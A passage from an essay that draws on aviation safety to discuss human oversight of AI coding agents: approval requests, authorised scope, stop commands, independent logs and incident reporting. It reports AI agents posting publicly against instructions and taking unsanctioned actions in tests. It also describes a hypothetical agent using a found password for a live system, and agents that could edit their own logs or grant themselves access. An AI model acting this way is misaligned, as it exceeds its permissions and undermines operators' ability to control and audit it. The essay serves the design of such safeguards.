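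People can also let an agent run and then check the result, as most of the practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they did. This works well for an edited file, but it can't prevent a payment or a public post.

Asking for approval less often can therefore improve oversight if the remaining requests are about the right actions. At ten seconds per request, approving all 59 actions in the median session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied would take almost ten minutes, and most requests would be for harmless steps such as reading a file. If only 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible and the agent asked only about those, the user would see a request about once every two sessions. This calculation applies the grid competition's idea of an attention budget, but it is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different collections of agents. As before, the difficulty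 is recognising the important actions reliably.

### Conformance as staying within scope

Open deployment has no settled strategy for an agent to match, so conformance mostly means staying within the authorised scope, meaning the actions, systems and data that the operator has permitted. Suppose the agent repairing a payment page is allowed to edit the project's files and run its tests. It might rewrite a function that the developer would have patched. The developer may dislike that strategy, but it is within scope. If the agent finds a password for the live payment system and uses it to test the repair, it is acting outside its scope, even if the developer would have done the same.

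An agent may respect every limit even if its strategy is unfamiliar, and it may exceed its permissions if it copies habits that are allowed only for its operator. Designers can leave the strategy open, which preserves the chance of a better plan, while keeping the limits strict.

Scope is also easier to check than strategy. Software can block an agent from opening certain files or contacting outside computers without judging its plan. But someone has to set the limits, and a request such as "tidy up this folder" leaves unclear whether the agent may delete old files. Permitting only listed actions is safer than forbidding listed ones, because a list of forbidden actions will miss some that nobody thought of. However, it also stops the agent more often when it needs to do something harmless.

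In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that had posted publicly against its instructions. The case shows that instructions alone are a weak control, particularly over public posts, which others may see and copy before anyone can delete them. Withholding the account or network access that an agent needs for posting is a stronger control than telling it not to post.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. Given the sample size, the underlying rate in those tests could plausibly be about 5 to 14 per cent. Ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities for such actions than a test does, so this isn't an estimate of how often users will encounter them. But even a modest rate adds up over many delegated tasks. At 8 per cent per task, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action in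 20 independent tasks would be about 81 per cent.

In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Testing before use worked in this case, but OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. An airline, by contrast, can't decide on its own that a new collision-avoidance system is ready for passengers.

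### Which control-room practices transfer?

The aviation rule for departing from an instruction would suit a coding agent with little change. Pilots who follow an advisory must change their path no more than necessary, tell the controller as soon as they can, and return to the original instruction once the conflict is over. A coding agent that finds its approved plan won't work could make the smallest change that solves the problem, report it, and go back to the plan. If the change would take it outside its scope, it should stop and ask, because it will usually have more than the 35 seconds a pilot may have.

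Designers of openly deployed agents can also fix priorities in advance, although the priorities differ from those in aviation. A coding agent can receive conflicting instructions from its user, the company that employs the user, and text in a file or web page that it reads while working. Designers can decide that the company's limits override the user's request and that text the agent reads has no authority. A command to stop should override everything else. In aviation, the machine has priority during the last seconds because it has coordinated the escape with the other aircraft. An agent working on a payment page has no comparable advantage over the person who tells it to stop, and stopping is usually safe. Where stopping isn't safe, such as halfway through moving a database, designers need to choose a safe stopping point before the agent starts.

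Safety equipment in aviation also has to keep working when the system it backs up fails. The FAA quotes a 1967 specification that collision avoidance "must not be dependent upon the ATC [air traffic control] system". Similarly, a coding agent's log, permissions and stop command should work even if the model behaves badly. If the agent can edit its own log or grant itself access, those controls are not independent safeguards, however well it explains its plans.

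Aviation's way of learning from accidents would also work for AI agents, if companies accepted it. The BFU investigated Überlingen under a law whose sole aim is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. It published the words spoken in the cockpit and traced them back to manuals, staffing and maintenance. A similar report on a coding agent would include its instructions, permissions and actions, and the approval requests its user had seen. The Japanese near miss shows that speed also matters, because a recommendation that takes 17 months can come too late. Agents from the same developer may share a fault across thousands of users, so a slow report could do more harm than it would for a fault at one airport.

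Other practices depend on the task being bounded. Pilots can rehearse their response to "climb" because there are only a few possible advisories, and regulators can test a system thoroughly because they know the conditions in which it will operate. Nobody can rehearse every action that a general agent might take. Giving the machine automatic priority also requires a narrow goal that everyone shares, and a machine can match an operator's habits only if the operator already has habits for the task.

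A firm can recover part of this by making the task smaller. It could let an agent update software libraries only in a test copy of its website, with no access to customers' data, and have trained staff approve each release. The staff could then learn what a normal update looks like, practise responding to failures and record how often the agent makes mistakes. That record would no longer be a good guide once the firm gave the agent access to the live site.
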